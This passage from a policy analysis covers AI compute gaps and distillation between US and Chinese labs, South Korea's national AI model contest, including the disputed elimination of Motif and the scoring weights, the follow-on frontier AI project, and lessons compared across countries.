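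Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly explains why the gap between American and Chinese models is not larger. American companies have accused Chinese labs of relying on it. Distillation lets a lab narrow the gap cheaply, but it requires a stronger model to copy, so the lab would tend to stay behind the leader.

A rough calculation suggests that Chinese labs are closer to American ones than their computing power alone would predict. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a lag of seven months corresponds to about 2.2 times less compute (4 raised to the power 7/12). Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing. China shares the remaining 29% with Europe, the Gulf states and every other American company, so the five have at least 2.4 times as much as all of China, and the real ratio must be much higher. Distillation,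 published research or more efficient engineering could explain why the lag isn't longer.

Chinese state funding does not play a large part in any of these explanations. It may have enlarged the pool of engineers and companies that the leading labs could draw on, but nobody has measured that effect.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has set up a public contest to build a national AI model, which neither the United States nor China has tried. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the government launched the contest in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Companies compete in teams for the use of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. After each round, the government drops the weakest teams and concentrates its support on the rest.

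The programme started with five teams. In January 2026 the government eliminated two, led by Naver Cloud (part of the country's largest internet company) and NC AI (a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft). It then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, through an extra selection. In August it cut Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

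The August decision to eliminate Motif was contentious because its model had the best score of the competing models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure that combines many tests. The model ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked the science ministry to publish the detailed scores.

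The judges gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. Of the 40 benchmark points, the international index counted for 25 and a Korean agency's tests for 15, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The ministry hasn't published how it converted the index scores, but a simple proportional conversion would give these results:

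| Team | Model | Index score | Points out of 25, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 11.75 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 9.25 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 8.75 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 7.75 |

On this conversion, Motif's lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points out of 100. The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the expert assessment and 5 in the user evaluation, so Motif could easily lose its lead in those two parts. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. It also looked into suspicions that entrants had tuned their models to the tests, and Artificial Analysis told it there was no sign of systematic memorisation.

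The contest's headline target was to keep pace with frontier models, but much of its scoring concerned adoption. If the ministry wanted the most capable model, its choice looks poor, because it dropped the strongest candidate on the international index. The scoring weights make more sense if it wanted a model that Korean companies and agencies would use, since SK Telecom already runs large commercial services and Upstage has connected its model to the web portal Daum.

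### Results and a change of plan

The ministry says the gap between the Korean models and the world's best narrowed from the first round to the second. This doesn't show that the contest caused the improvement. Motif did best on the international index even though it joined after the others and so had less time with government support.

The support is also small. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which would cost around 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. If one B200 does the work of up to three H100s, a team has less than 0.2% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With this amount, a team can build a good model by copying known methods efficiently, but it can run few of the experiments that produce new ones.

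By October the government had decided the contest would not be enough. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate project in which the state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, possibly through a new company that brings together the country's top developers. About 3.9 trillion won would go towards 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, or about $290,000 each, which presumably covers more than the chips. The other 800 billion won would buy training data. Companies would have to match the government's investment.

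The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said companies and experts agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources instead of spreading them. This is the argument for pooling chips in a national project, on a smaller scale. Some of the companies Ryu consulted could receive the money, so they had an interest in the answer. But the project's size supports their view. Even if each new chip did the work of ten H100s, the entire project would have 100,000 H100 equivalents, about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Dividing that among several teams would leave each with very little.

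Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies, but said the project could aim to come close to the top Chinese models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). With matching private money, the project would have about $7 billion, or 1% of what the four biggest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. They can either join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a technology management professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both projects. He told Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that companies and agencies would probably use the frontier model if it succeeded. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon answers that many industries need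 cheaper, faster or more secure models rather than the largest one. Bae has a point about cost, but a company that wants a small specialised model can often adapt one that another developer has released for free.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said the contest itself was supposed to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A target of 95% of the best model's performance rises whenever an American lab releases a better model. Unlike Japan in 1982, South Korea let the companies choose the technical method, but it fixed the size and format of its support in advance and found within about 15 months that both were out of date.

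Ryu acknowledged that elimination had also stigmatised the companies that lost. That risk may deter strong companies with plenty of private customers from entering a public contest, leaving the government to choose among weaker ones.

South Korea is also paying directly for adoption. The government's 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for a programme that would give the public access to chatbots and agents built on Korean models, with capacity for about ten million users a day (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The programme would receive about a twentieth of the planned investment in the frontier project, but could affect far more people's use of AI in its first year.

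South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, cutting 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposals and adding 10.3 trillion elsewhere (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). If the funding for the frontier project survived those changes, the ministry plans to invite bids immediately and start work in March.

### Comparing countries

DeepSeek and Moonshot got close to the frontier as private companies, so a lab doesn't need the state to run its research. Steady public funding doesn't guarantee commercial success, even for strong companies. Japan's computer makers were among the best in the world, but a decade of public money didn't give them a product that customers wanted.

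The comparison can't show how much faster or slower AI would have progressed without each programme. The countries differed in their chips, private capital, number of researchers and home markets, and their programmes had different goals. Japan and DARPA were looking for a way to make machines reason, which nobody had yet found. South Korea knows that large language models work and is trying to build a good one, which is much easier to plan and to pay for in stages. The success of China's labs may be due more to the country's many engineers and fierce commercial competition than to any policy, so a country without those advantages could copy the policy and get a different result.

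Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems, and South Korea has accidentally set one up. The teams' scores in August were close, but three teams kept their government chips and Motif lost its chips. If the three pull well ahead of Motif over the next year, the chips probably helped. If Motif instead keeps its lead on the international index, the chips probably mattered less than the quality of its researchers. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and Motif might win a place in the frontier project, which would spoil the comparison.
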